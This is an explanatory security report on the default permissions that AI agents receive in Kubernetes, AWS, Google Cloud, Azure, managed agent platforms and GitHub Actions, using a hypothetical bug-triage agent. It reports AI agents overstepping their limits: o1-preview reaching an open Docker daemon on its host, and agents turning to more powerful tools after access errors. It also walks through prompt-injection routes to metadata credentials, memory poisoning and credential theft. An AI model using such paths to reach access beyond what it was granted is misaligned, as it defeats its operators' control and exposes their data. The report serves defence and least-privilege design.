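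A network policy also cannot block traffic between a pod and the node it runs on, because Kubernetes always allows it. This matters if the node runs a powerful service that requires no login. In OpenAI's test of o1-preview, the model found an open Docker daemon on its host. If the daemon had been listening on the pod's own node, a network policy that blocked all other traffic would not have prevented access to it.

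### Isolation from the node

Kubernetes can give a container less protection than plain Docker does. Docker applies its seccomp profile, which blocks certain system calls, unless someone turns it off. In Kubernetes, a pod that doesn't specify a profile runs without one unless an administrator has changed a setting on the node. That setting, whose design document is Kubernetes' *KEP-2413*, gives such pods the container runtime's default profile. Without it, the triage agent could make system calls in the cluster that Docker blocked when the company ran the same image on a single machine. A privileged container never has a seccomp filter, whatever the node's setting.

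Kubernetes leaves the seccomp filter off by default for compatibility. It kept this default when its seccomp support became stable in version 1.19. Kubernetes (2021) called this "totally fine" for upgrades, since a new filter could break programs that had worked before. It also acknowledged that the default would leave more workloads running without seccomp, which "should be fixed in the long term". Version 1.22 introduced the node setting to fix this. The AppArmor default is stricter, because Kubernetes applies the runtime's profile on nodes that support it.

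Kubernetes also leaves the choice of user to the image unless the specification names one, so the agent runs as root if the image does. Kubernetes (2026) warns that the kernel sees this root user as root on the host, and that a process that breaks out of the container keeps that power. User namespaces, which Docker also offers, would limit the damage. Kubernetes developed them slowly:

| Version | Status of user namespaces for pods |
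|---|---|
| 1.25 | First experimental (alpha) release |
| 1.30 | Beta, off by default |
| 1.33 | Available by default, but each pod must ask for them |
| 1.36 | Stable, and each pod must still ask for them |

To run a pod in its own user namespace, a deployer on Linux now needs only to set `hostUsers` to false. Early on, Kubernetes had to change the owner of every file in an attached volume, which made pods with large volumes very slow to start. Newer Linux kernels avoid this delay by translating the ownership when they attach the volume. User namespaces also let a pod hold some administrative powers safely. A container with NET_ADMIN, for example, can then reconfigure its own network but not the host's.

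Version 1.37 also moved rootless mode to beta, a feature that is easy to confuse with user namespaces for pods. According to Kubernetes (2026), rootless mode lets the kubelet and the other programs that manage a node run as an ordinary user. User namespaces change the pod instead, while those programs still run as root. A company can use both, but upgrading to 1.37 does not by itself put the triage agent in a user namespace.

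### The Pod Security Standards

Kubernetes defines three sets of rules for pods, called the Pod Security Standards, which are privileged, baseline and restricted, from least to most strict. A built-in component, stable since version 1.25, rejects new pods that break the rules, but an administrator first has to choose a standard for a namespace or the whole cluster. Until then, Kubernetes accepts every pod, which amounts to the privileged standard.

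Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* sets out the rules, of which these are the most important for an agent:

| Setting | Privileged | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged containers | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Using the node's own network or process list | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Attaching folders from the node | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Adding capabilities | Any | 13 named capabilities | Only NET_BIND_SERVICE, after dropping all others |
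| Seccomp | Any setting | The pod may not turn it off explicitly | The pod must have a profile |
| Running as root | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Gaining extra privileges after starting | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The baseline standard prevents the most dangerous choices a deployer can make. It would stop a team from running the triage agent in privileged mode or giving it the node's Docker daemon socket. But it leaves the defaults in place, because Kubernetes designed it to accept a pod with a minimal specification. Such a pod passes even though it runs as root with no seccomp filter, because its specification doesn't explicitly turn the filter off. Baseline also limits the capabilities a pod may add to 13, which are Docker's default set without NET_RAW. However, it checks only the additions listed in the pod's specification, so a container runtime that grants NET_RAW by default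 will still grant it.

The restricted standard does change the defaults, because under it Kubernetes would reject the triage agent's minimal specification until the team chose a seccomp profile, ruled out running as root, dropped the capabilities and blocked privilege escalation. Kubernetes recommends this standard for security-critical applications and less trusted users, although some software will not run under it. The triage agent reads text from strangers and needs no special powers on its node, so it fits this recommendation well and should lose little functionality.

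Even the restricted standard allows the service-account token and does not limit ordinary network connections. It makes taking over the node much harder for the agent, but it does not affect what the agent can do through the API server or send to an outside address. The company has to control those separately, by removing the token and writing a network policy that its network plugin enforces.

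## What cloud identity does a workload receive by default?

The nodes in the company's cluster are virtual machines rented from a cloud provider. Each machine can have its own identity in the provider's IAM system, separate from the pod's service account, which may give access to stored files, databases and other machines. Google attaches an identity to most new machines, and in older organisations it may have very broad permissions. Amazon and Microsoft leave that to the customer. On all three clouds, almost any process on a machine can use the machine's identity, and in a cluster that can include every pod.

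### How a machine gets an identity

A program that calls a cloud's API has to prove who it is. Cloud providers let customers attach an identity to the machine the program runs on, which avoids storing a permanent key there that can leak and that somebody has to distribute and replace. *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, describes how this works on the company's rented virtual machines. The customer creates a role, specifies which actions and resources it covers, and attaches it to a machine at launch or later. A machine can have only one role, but many machines can share a role, and a change to it affects them all.

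Software on the machine gets temporary credentials for the role from the instance metadata service. It does not need a password, because running on the machine is sufficient. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, new credentials become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. Azure works similarly, and Microsoft describes its token service as accessible to any application on the virtual machine that can make web requests.

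An agent can use these credentials without looking for them, because Amazon's command-line tool and programming libraries fetch them automatically. If the triage agent ran the tool on a machine with a role, it would already be logged in and might not know whose permissions it was using.

### What IMDSv2 protects against

In 2019 Amazon introduced a second version of its metadata service, IMDSv2. The first version answers a single ordinary web request. With the second, a program must first obtain a session token through a PUT request, a type that websites seldom use, and then present the token whenever it asks for data. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* lists four weaknesses that this helps to guard against:

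| Weakness | How IMDSv2 helps |
|---|---|
| A web firewall that passes outsiders' requests to the metadata service | Most such firewalls do not pass on PUT requests |
| A reverse proxy (a server that relays requests to others behind it) that does the same | The service gives no token to a request with the header that proxies normally add |
| Server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider choose where an application sends a request | The outsider would also have to make the application send a PUT request and then present the token |
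| A machine that forwards network traffic for outsiders by mistake | The hop limit stops the token from leaving the machine |

The hop limit is the number of network steps that the reply containing the token may travel. Each machine that forwards the reply subtracts one from the limit and discards the reply if the result is zero. With a limit of 1, a process on the machine itself receives the token, but the machine cannot forward the reply any further.

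In all four cases, an outsider tries to reach the metadata service through an intermediary that forwards requests, whereas an agent with a command line is already on the machine. AWS points out that legitimate software requests its own token. An agent can do the same. IMDSv2 probably does more to restrain an agent whose only tool fetches web pages. If that tool cannot send a PUT request, a prompt injection that directs the agent to the metadata service would fail under IMDSv2 but could succeed under IMDSv1.

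Many machines still accept IMDSv1. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, a setting made at launch takes precedence, followed by the account's default for the region and then by the machine image. If none of them specifies a version, the machine accepts both. The Amazon Linux 2023 image, however, requires IMDSv2, and Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025), a study by a security consultancy, notes that newly released machine types support only IMDSv2. A company can also set an account default that requires IMDSv2, but it affects only machines launched afterwards.

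### Defaults in the three clouds

The providers differ mainly in whether a new machine gets an identity that nobody asked for:

| Cloud | Identity of a new virtual machine | Initial permissions | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No general-purpose role unless the customer attaches one | Those the customer put in the role | Same |
| Google | The default compute service account, if someone creates the machine in the web console or with the command-line tool | None until someone grants them, in organisations created since 3 May 2024 | Often the broad Editor role |
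| Azure | None unless the customer enables a managed identity | Those the customer grants | Same |

Every Amazon machine automatically has one identity, the instance identity role. Its credentials are always available from the metadata service. But they work only with a few Amazon services, for purposes such as sending security data, so an agent that found them could do very little with them.

Google creates the default compute service account when a customer turns on virtual machines in a project, the unit that holds a customer's resources. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a deployer can choose another account for a machine or none at all. The default account used to receive the Editor role automatically, and in many organisations it still does. This role lets the account create and delete resources in most of Google's cloud services. Google Cloud now blocks the automatic grant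 in every organisation created on or after 3 May 2024, and in some created in the preceding three months.

Whether a default account gets the Editor role therefore depends more on the age of the organisation than on the age of the machine. If a company joined Google Cloud in 2022 and never adopted the policy that stops automatic grants, a project it creates today can still get a default account with that role. Adopting the policy now would prevent further grants, but the company would still have to replace the role on accounts that already hold it. Projects outside any organisation have no organisation policies, so their default accounts presumably still get the role too.

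Google also limits what a machine can do through an older mechanism called access scopes. Software on the machine can generally perform an action only if both the account's role and the machine's scopes allow it. The default scopes permit reading from cloud storage and writing logs and performance data, but not creating or deleting machines. Tenable warned in *The Default Toxic Combination of GCP Compute Engine Instances* (2023) that a machine with the default scopes could still read all the storage in the project if its account had the Editor role. A prompt injection in a bug report could lead an agent on such a machine to expose all of those files.

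Access scopes are an unreliable safeguard because they do not apply to calls made through gRPC, a common alternative to ordinary web requests. Google now recommends giving machines the widest scope and controlling access through roles instead. This is good advice for a company that has narrowed its roles, but a team that widens the scope and keeps the Editor role removes the main remaining limit on the machine's access.

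The same account may also run the company's software builds. In mid-2024, Google Cloud began making it the default account for new projects in Cloud Build, its build service. If an administrator gives the account an extra permission to make a build work, every machine that uses the account gets that permission too.

On Azure, a workload has no managed identity until someone requests one. Microsoft's *Discover the managed identities authentication flow* explains that Azure then creates an identity for the machine in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, and configures the machine's metadata service to issue tokens for it. According to Microsoft's *What are managed identities for Azure resources?*, the customer never handles the underlying credentials. This prevents a developer from accidentally publishing a permanent key, but it does not stop an agent on the machine from requesting a token.

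### Why containers share the machine's identity

A metadata service of this kind identifies the machine a request comes from, not the program running on it, so any container that can reach the service can get the machine's credentials. Suppose the triage agent shares a node with a backup program, and the team has given the node's role permission to read and delete backups. The agent then has that permission too, even though its own pod has no role.

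Amazon's decision not to attach a role by default gives little protection here, because nodes in its managed Kubernetes service, EKS, have a role for their own work. According to *Identity and Access Management*, AWS's guide to good practice on EKS, that role by default includes permissions for the software that connects pods to the network. In effect, all pods on the node can attach and detach network interfaces, assign IP addresses and download container images from the company's registry. The triage agent could use the network permissions to disrupt other applications and the registry permission to inspect their software.

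The hop limit can prevent this sharing. A container with its own virtual network is usually one hop further from the metadata service than the machine, so a limit of 1 keeps the token from reaching the container. But some legitimate programs in containers need the service, so Amazon Linux 2023 sets the limit to 2, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*.

On EKS, the limit depends on how the nodes were created. AWS sets it to 1 for managed node groups that run Amazon Linux 2023 and were created without a launch template (a saved machine configuration). If a launch template specifies a custom image, the default is 2. AWS's best practices guide also gives 2 for nodes created with eksctl, a setup tool, or with Amazon's CloudFormation templates. Two teams could therefore run the same triage agent with the same pod specification, and only one agent might be able to use its node's role.

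Even a limit of 1 doesn't always work. In October 2025 Latacora tested it on ECS, Amazon's own system for running containers, with IMDSv2 required. ECS can connect containers to the network in several ways, and Latacora tried three of them:

| Network mode | Could the container reach the metadata service? |
|---|---|
| Bridge, the default, in which containers use Docker's virtual network | No |
| awsvpc, in which each group of containers has its own network interface | Yes |
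| Host, in which containers use the machine's network directly | Yes |

Amazon recommends awsvpc because it gives customers more control over network traffic, but a customer who follows this advice and relies on the hop limit leaves the machine's role exposed. The cloud's network firewall rules cannot block the metadata service either. A separate Amazon setting blocks it in awsvpc mode, but the equivalent setting in host mode also prevents the container from using its own role. Latacora found no effective way to block the metadata service in host mode while letting the container keep its role.

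Access to the machine's role can also expose other containers' credentials. Latacora describes an attack called ECScape, in which a container with few permissions used the machine's role to impersonate the machine's ECS software and receive the credentials of every container there. Giving the triage agent a narrow role of its own would not have prevented this. Amazon's Fargate avoids the problem by isolating each group of containers. Latacora also found that the newer ECS Managed Instances block metadata access by default in awsvpc mode.

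Standard clusters in GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, have a similar default. The security company Trend Micro says that pods have full access to the node's metadata server unless someone restricts it. If the node uses the default compute account and that account still has the Editor role, every ordinary pod on the node shares one of the broadest identities in the project.

### Identities for individual workloads

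All three providers can now give a pod its own cloud identity. On EKS, an administrator links an IAM role to a Kubernetes service account. AWS (2025) calls the newer of its two methods EKS Pod Identity. A program on each node uses the pod's token to obtain temporary credentials for the linked role and passes them to the pod. AWS recommends a separate role for each application. *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity*, also from AWS, describes how to narrow a role's permissions for particular pods, so a company does not need a new role for each variation.

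A pod that uses Pod Identity can still get the node's credentials unless an administrator blocks access to the metadata service. Amazon's libraries try the pod's own role first, so an ordinary program will probably never use the node's credentials. An agent that gets an "access denied" error might try them, much as agents moved on to more powerful tools in the experiments by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues.

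Google's version does replace the node's identity for most pods. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* explains that a substitute metadata server on each node intercepts the pod's requests. The server obtains a Kubernetes token that identifies the pod and exchanges it for a cloud token, which lasts an hour by default. The pod cannot reach the machine's own metadata server unless it uses the node's network directly. Google Cloud notes that this protection is always on in GKE's Autopilot clusters, but an administrator has to enable it in Standard clusters.

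Google identifies a pod partly by the names of its namespace and service account, and clusters in the same project share a pool of identities. If a test cluster and a production cluster in one project use the same names, their pods can have the same cloud permissions. A company testing a new version of its triage agent could then accidentally give it production access. The company can prevent this by putting the clusters in separate projects or by using rules that apply to only one cluster.

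Microsoft Entra Workload ID takes the same general approach on Azure. The pod exchanges its Kubernetes token for an Entra token that represents the pod's own identity, so the deployer does not have to grant the permission to the whole node.

These systems separate pods only if the pods cannot interfere with the node. Trend Micro's *An Investigation of AWS Credential Exposure via Overprivileged Containers* found that a container with extra network privileges could intercept other pods' credentials on EKS. Amazon replied that this was expected behaviour within the node's trust boundary and that customers were responsible for limiting such containers. The Pod Security Standards therefore still matter after a company gives every application its own role.

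The triage agent needs a cloud identity only if it reaches its model through the company's cloud account. Otherwise, on EKS, the company could give the agent's service account no role and block the pod's access to the metadata service. It should not turn the service off for the whole node, because other components depend on it. On a machine without Kubernetes, AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* suggests local firewall rules that block some or all processes from reaching the service. An agent running as root could remove such a rule, so it needs to run as a less privileged user.

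### How common excess permission is

The newest figures come from cloud security vendors. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), a summary of a longer report from February, found that 18% of organisations had overprivileged roles that Amazon's AI services could assume. In 13%, the exposure was critical. Tenable used data from "diverse public cloud and enterprise environments" but gives no sample size in the summary, and it sells a product that finds and removes such permissions.

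The 18% is the share of organisations with at least one such role. It does not measure how many AI workloads have too much access or whether an agent ever used the permissions. Among the roles for Amazon's AI products, 73% of those for SageMaker, which developers use to build and run models, were idle, as were 70% of those for agents in Bedrock, its service for AI applications. The products themselves may have created some roles, since agent-building tools can do this during setup.

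Tenable also reports that 52% of non-human identities, such as service accounts and roles, had critical excessive permissions, compared with 37% of human ones. More than a third of these overprivileged non-human identities were inactive. Microsoft researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026) report in *Breached in 86 seconds* that 51% of the workload identities observed in production were completely inactive. Microsoft also sells cloud security products, and its researchers do not give a sample size either.

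Both sets of figures suggest that companies seldom clean up machine permissions, but neither measures what an agent can reach. An unused role elsewhere in the account is a danger only if the agent, or someone controlling the agent, can assume that role. Excess permissions on the agent's own node or pod are a more direct problem because the agent can use them immediately.

### Why unused permission costs more with an agent

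Leaving an unused permission in place can be reasonable for an ordinary program, especially a small one that never handles outsiders' data. Removing the permission takes work and could break something if the team misjudges what the program needs.

An agent can use the unused permission without anyone changing its code. A simple program makes much the same calls on every run, but the triage agent may handle a thousand bug reports before it gets one that contains a prompt injection or that it cannot reproduce without more data. The permission is available on every run, so the risk of leaving it in place grows with the number and variety of tasks.

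The usual way of removing excess permissions also works less well for agents. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer reads past activity logs and drafts a policy containing only the permissions a role has used. This suits a program whose future calls will resemble its past ones. But if an agent has read a database it did not need, the new policy would include that access. The policy could also omit a permission the agent needs only once a month. The team should therefore base the policy on the agent's task and use the logs only as a check.

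Monitoring is a poor substitute for removing the permission. Sharma and Sedai found that legitimate and hostile requests to Azure's metadata service used the same address and headers, so a security team could not use either to tell them apart. In the breach they reconstructed, a malicious software package arrived in a pod running an AI model, and the pod's identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds later.

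## What permissions do managed agent platforms create automatically?

A company can also run its agent on a managed platform, where the cloud provider runs the machines and containers and the team supplies little more than the agent's code. The team has no nodes or pods to secure, but the agent still needs a cloud identity to call a model or write a log, and a team in a hurry will probably accept whichever one the platform offers. In 2026, Unit 42 published studies of the default identities supplied by Amazon and Google, which found that both gave an agent access to data unrelated to that agent.

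### The role from Amazon's starter toolkit

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its starter toolkit is a command-line program that creates a runtime (the hosted environment the agent runs in), a memory store, a repository for the container image and, unless the developer names an existing one, an IAM role. In April 2026 Unit 42 reported that the role it creates had wildcard permissions covering every resource of several types in the AWS account, although the agent needed only the few resources the toolkit had made for it.

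Suppose the company deploys its bug-triage agent this way, in an account where other teams run agents too:

| What the role covered | What the triage agent needs | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's memory, for reading and writing | Its own memory | A request must include the memory's ID |
| Every code interpreter | One at most | The interpreter's own role, which may allow little |
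| Every other agent, for starting it | None | The other agent's permissions and instructions |
| Every container image in the account | Its own image | Unit 42 describes downloading images, not changing them |

An AgentCore memory holds the state of an agent's conversations, so reading one can expose whatever people have told that agent. Writing to one may be worse, because the agent later reads the intruder's text as part of its own records, and that text can work like a prompt injection whose origin nobody can see. Requiring the memory's ID was a weak barrier, because other permissions in the same role could reveal it.

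A code interpreter is a sandbox in which an agent runs code it has written. The code runs with the permissions of the interpreter's own IAM role instead of the agent's. An agent with modest permissions could therefore do more by running code in an interpreter with broader permissions, or by starting a more powerful agent and having it do the work. Parkinson and colleagues include this kind of indirect access in "effective authority". A reviewer who read only the triage agent's role would see that it can use interpreters, but not what each interpreter can do.

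The images may contain source code and internal files, and some of them belong to applications that have no connection with agents.

All four permissions applied only within the AWS account, and an attacker had to control an agent before misusing them. How hard that is depends on the agent's tools. A prompt injection has no obvious way to make the triage agent call AWS if the agent can only read issues and post comments, but if it also has a command line, or writes and runs its own code, the attacker could use any permission the role grants.

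### Twenty agents and twenty memories

Suppose the account has 20 agents with one memory each. If each role covers only its own agent's memory, there are 20 agent-memory pairs with access. With the wildcard, every agent can use every memory, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, of which 380 are unnecessary. For *n* agents, the number of unnecessary pairs is *n*(*n* − 1), which grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

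Adding a 21st agent raises the total from 400 pairs to 441. Of the 41 new pairs, only the one that gives the new agent access to its own memory is useful. Another 20 give the new agent access to the older agents' memories, and the last 20 give the older agents access to the new memory. The team that deploys the 21st agent therefore widens the access of 20 agents it may know nothing about, without editing their roles.

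The pairs are not equally dangerous, so the risk to a single memory also matters. If, for illustration, each agent independently had a 1% chance per year of falling under an attacker's control, a given memory would have a 1% chance of exposure through an agent with narrow roles. The wildcard would raise that to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, because any of the 20 agents could expose the memory. Real agents in one account often share libraries and models and would tend to be compromised together, which makes the true figure lower. But they also differ a good deal in how exposed they are. Under the wildcard, the memory of an HR assistant that only employees can talk to would be no safer than the triage agent, which reads text from strangers all day.

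Separate accounts reduce the surplus even if nobody changes the roles. If the company spreads the 20 agents evenly over four accounts, each account has 25 pairs, so the total falls from 400 to 100 and the surplus from 380 to 80.

### Google's shared service agent

Google's equivalent service, Vertex AI Agent Engine, ran agents by default under a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can work in a customer's project. Unit 42's *Double Agents* found that this account could list every storage bucket in the project and read every file in them. Code running in the agent could get the account's token from the metadata service, as a program on an ordinary cloud machine can.

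The same identity had other permissions. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a study from the security company XM Cyber, lists access to agents' chat sessions and memories, and permission to write logs and performance data. The triage agent needs to write logs and use its own sessions and memory. It might need one bucket if it stores files, but it doesn't need access to the rest of the company's storage.

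Google's arrangement also makes it harder to remove excess permissions from one agent at a time. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, the agents a customer deploys share the service account. If an administrator grants that account a new permission for one agent, all of them get it. With 20 agents in a project, the resulting access resembles the 400 pairs in the AgentCore example, but the administrator has one shared account to narrow instead of 20 separate roles.

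The harm was limited partly because the storage permissions were read-only, so an agent could copy the company's files but not change or delete them. The identity's tokens also had very broad scopes, which extended to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. But, as on Google's virtual machines, a scope gives no access without a matching permission, and Google did not grant one by default. Unit 42 calls this an effective boundary but objects that the scopes leave a latent risk, because they would not stop an agent from using the missing permission if an administrator later granted it.

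The identity could also download restricted Google container images, including those that run the service. Google confirmed to Unit 42 that the service agent cannot alter the production images, because of controls that nobody can override. A compromised agent at one company therefore could not have tampered with the software that runs other customers' agents.

For many companies, the Google default was probably worse than the Amazon one, although Unit 42 gave the Amazon finding the more alarming name, "Agent God Mode". Amazon's wildcards covered agents, their parts and container images. Google's default let an agent read storage buckets without an ID or second identity, and those buckets can hold anything from customer records to backups of whole databases.

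### How the vendors replied

Unit 42 reported the AgentCore role to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS said the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details in December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. It did not dispute the finding, and said that the generated roles have a flat permission structure that does not follow least privilege and that they "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing, and advised customers to write a custom role for each production agent. This advice is clear, but the warning does not change the default role.

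Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and agents, and recommended that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes the documentation change as the way Google addressed the problem. Google also changed how its development kit deploys agents. Unit 42 notes that its demonstration code may no longer work as a result, but that does not mean the service agent lost any permissions.

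Shparaga and Hasson of XM Cyber described two ways that people could use an agent platform to gain access they did not have themselves. In the first, a user with permission to update an agent could supply new code and act with the service agent's permissions. The second involved Ray on Vertex AI, a service for spreading AI work across many machines. A user with the read-only "Viewer" role could get root access to a cluster's main machine, and from there use an identity that could read and write storage and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. That identity could not change IAM because its token had limited scope. Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed.

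Google's position is reasonable up to a point in the first case, because on most platforms anyone who can replace a program's code can usually do what the program can do. The damage came from the program's broad permissions. The second case is much harder to defend, because an administrator who makes someone a viewer does not expect to give them root access.

### What has changed since

In June 2026, AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, part of the starter toolkit's documentation, still advertised automatic role creation as "Instant Setup", though it recommended a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. But AWS warned the same month that the IAM policies the CLI created gave broad access for rapid prototyping and were unsuitable for production. Version 1.0 of the CLI came out in October.

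The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* is narrower than the one Unit 42 found. As of December 2026, it includes no permission to use memories, code interpreters or other agents, so a team has to add whichever of these permissions its agent needs. The sample's image permissions still cover every repository in the account's region. A second sample, for agents that a team deploys directly as code, has no image permissions. The first sample also lets the agent obtain a token on a user's behalf by supplying a user ID, without proof from a login system. AWS advises production teams to deny this action if their application can use login tokens instead.

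A company that used the toolkit should check the roles in its own account, because the sample in the documentation may not match what the toolkit generates, and roles created last year do not change when AWS updates the documentation.

AWS has also added ways to restrict access without rewriting the agent's role, including a policy attached to the memory. Classmethod's *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies* describes a March 2026 test on a memory that the starter toolkit had created. The policy denied access to every role except one. In AWS, a denial overrides a permission, so 20 such policies would remove all 380 surplus pairs in the example even if every role kept its wildcard.

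According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, since October teams using the newer version of the runtime have been able to write one role that restricts each session to its own data. This addresses a smaller version of the same problem, in which one agent serves many users and could mix up their data. In November AWS added policies that set limits on AgentCore resources across a whole organisation, which a central security team can impose without waiting for each developer. Someone has to turn on each of these controls.

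Google went further and created a separate kind of identity for agents, called Agent Identity. In spring 2026 its setup guide recommended Agent Identity, then in preview, but the shared service agent was still the default. *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July that Agent Identity had become generally available. Google Cloud says that, unlike service accounts, these identities are not shared between workloads by default, other accounts cannot impersonate them, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for them. It is unclear whether a team that doesn't choose an identity now gets an Agent Identity or still gets the shared service agent.

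Agent Identity also protects against credential theft. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, which uses the service's new name, explains that Google ties the credentials to the environment the agent runs in, so a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. This would hinder an attacker who takes credentials out of the cloud, as happened in the breach that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed. It does not restrain an agent that uses its own credentials within that environment. The company has to do that by limiting the identity's permissions, which is at least possible when each agent has a separate identity.

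### What BeyondTrust's findings add

In September 2026 the security company BeyondTrust described two flaws in AgentCore's Python library. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports that the library did not properly check the names of software packages that an agent asked to install, so someone who could influence a name could run commands in the code interpreter. AWS fixed the first flaw in April, but the researcher Sergio Garcia found a way around the fix, and AWS released a second fix in July. Both flaws scored 7.3 out of 10 for severity on the older of two scales in use.

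These were vulnerabilities, not permissive defaults, and upgrading to version 1.18.1 removes them. AWS (2026) advises customers who cannot upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated text to the affected function. AWS is in effect telling developers to treat their own agent's output as untrusted, which is sensible for an agent that reads bug reports from the public.

BeyondTrust's work is relevant to the default roles because the damage an attacker could do depended on the interpreter's permissions. The commands ran inside the interpreter's sandbox and did not escape it. If the customer had attached a role to the interpreter, an attacker could get the role's temporary credentials and do whatever it allowed. Without a role, there were no AWS credentials to take. A wildcard permission over interpreters increases the risk because an attacker who controls any agent in the account can look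 for the interpreter with the most permissive role.

Within months, the bug had two catalogue numbers and AWS had released two new versions of the library, but AWS only issued a warning about the role. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* calls the role a failure of authorisation design, not a single bug that a vendor can patch. That description is fair, but a vendor can still change the role its tool creates.

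### Ease of first use

Amazon has since extended automatic roles beyond agents. In August 2026, AWS released role manager, an account setting that creates an IAM role whenever a customer sets up a supported service in the web console (AWS, 2026). AWS argues in a blog post that nearly every new project begins with IAM, that the work is repetitive, and that newcomers should be able to run something within minutes and refine the permissions later.

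AWS also notes that when a customer creates a function in Lambda, its service for running short programs, it cannot know which other services the customer's code will call. Any narrower policy would break some customers' programs, so role manager attaches PowerUserAccess, which gives access to AWS services but not to the management of IAM, organisations or account settings.

Role manager is off by default in most accounts. According to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*, it is on in accounts that customers open through a new, simplified sign-up, and they cannot turn it off until they activate advanced features. So the broadest automatic roles go to the customers who are likely to know least about IAM. AWS's *Overview of role templates* lists the power-user template for five of the eight supported services. One of them is EventBridge, which passes events between applications.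 Yet AWS's blog post uses an EventBridge rule as its example of a task whose permissions AWS has already worked out. AgentCore can also take its role from role manager, but the list has no template for it, so it is unclear what permissions such an agent would receive.

The argument from unknown code is fairly good for Lambda but weak for the AgentCore starter toolkit, which had just created the agent's memory and image repository and so already had their names. AWS's advice for production includes a permission limited to a single repository. A toolkit that created a similarly limited role at the start would have been about as quick to use. Requests would have failed later, when a developer added a second memory or wanted one agent to call another. Such failures are annoying in a prototype, but they are the visible kind of error that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred.

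The drawback to this saving is that a test deployment may become a production one without anyone noticing. This can happen just by giving real users the address of a working prototype, and the role does not expire when it does. AWS tells customers to disable role manager and narrow the permissions of its roles before going live, and it offers some customers 90 days of free analysis to help them find unused access. But disabling role manager does not change existing roles, so someone still has to review them.

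Neither AWS nor Unit 42 reports how often prototypes go live with their original roles. With wildcards, even a low rate would be a problem, because a single unchanged role covers all 20 memories in the example. If each of the 20 agents independently had a 10% chance of reaching production with its role unchanged, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

If a prototype shares an account with production agents, its role covers their memories even before it goes live. AWS says the generated roles are for development and testing, but even that use is safe only in a separate account with nothing valuable in it. There, a broad automatic role is a reasonable trade-off for a quick start. The company could test its triage agent in such an account and then deploy it in another, under a role that someone has written for it.

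## What can an agent do inside a CI system by default?

The bug-triage agent's work begins in the company's CI system, which starts a job whenever someone opens an issue. On GitHub, each job automatically gets a token for the repository. The job can also use any stored password or key that its configuration names, and it can send data to any internet address. Whether the token can also change the code depends largely on when the company joined GitHub.

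A CI system needs this much access to be useful. It has to run other people's code to test proposed changes, and it needs credentials to publish releases where users download them. GitHub describes CI tools as offering "remote code execution as a service", which makes them a prime target for attackers.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI system, runs about 71 million jobs a day, according to company figures cited by Houwing (2026) in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. Houwing writes that many early defaults favoured ease of use over security, and some still apply in older repositories.

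### The job token

GitHub creates a token for each job, and an organisation chooses whether the token's default access is permissive or restricted. According to GitHub's reference list, *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, a job under the permissive setting can read and write the code, issues, pull requests (proposed changes to the code), published packages and deployments. Under the restricted setting, it can read the code and packages but has no access to issues or pull requests. The restricted setting takes precedence if the enterprise, the organisation or the repository uses it.

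GitHub made the restricted setting the default for new organisations in 2023 but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). In a newer organisation, the triage agent could not post a comment until someone added that permission to the workflow file, where a reviewer can see it. In an older organisation, the same file without that addition might let the agent change the project's code.

Workflows could originally approve pull requests too, which satisfied a rule requiring approval for each change. According to Houwing, GitHub added a setting in 2022 to prevent this but left approval enabled so that existing workflows would not break.

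Neither level lets a job log in to a cloud provider. The workflow's author has to add that permission, and the cloud role then determines what the job can do there.

### Events and secrets

GitHub calls stored passwords and keys secrets. The event that starts a job determines whether the job can use them. *Triggers and Privilege* (2026), a reference for people who write workflows, compares the main events:

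| Event | Who can cause it | Most the token can do | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pushes code to the repository | Collaborators | Read and write | Available |
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone | Read | Withheld |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Read and write | Available |
| Someone opens an issue or comments | Anyone | Read and write | Available |

A fork is a copy of a repository that its owner can change freely. When someone proposes a change from a fork, the ordinary `pull_request` event runs the proposer's version of the workflow. GitHub withholds secrets from that run because a stranger may have written the workflow. The limits on these runs also stopped maintainers from labelling such proposals automatically, so in 2020 GitHub added `pull_request_target`, which runs the maintainers' version with secrets available.

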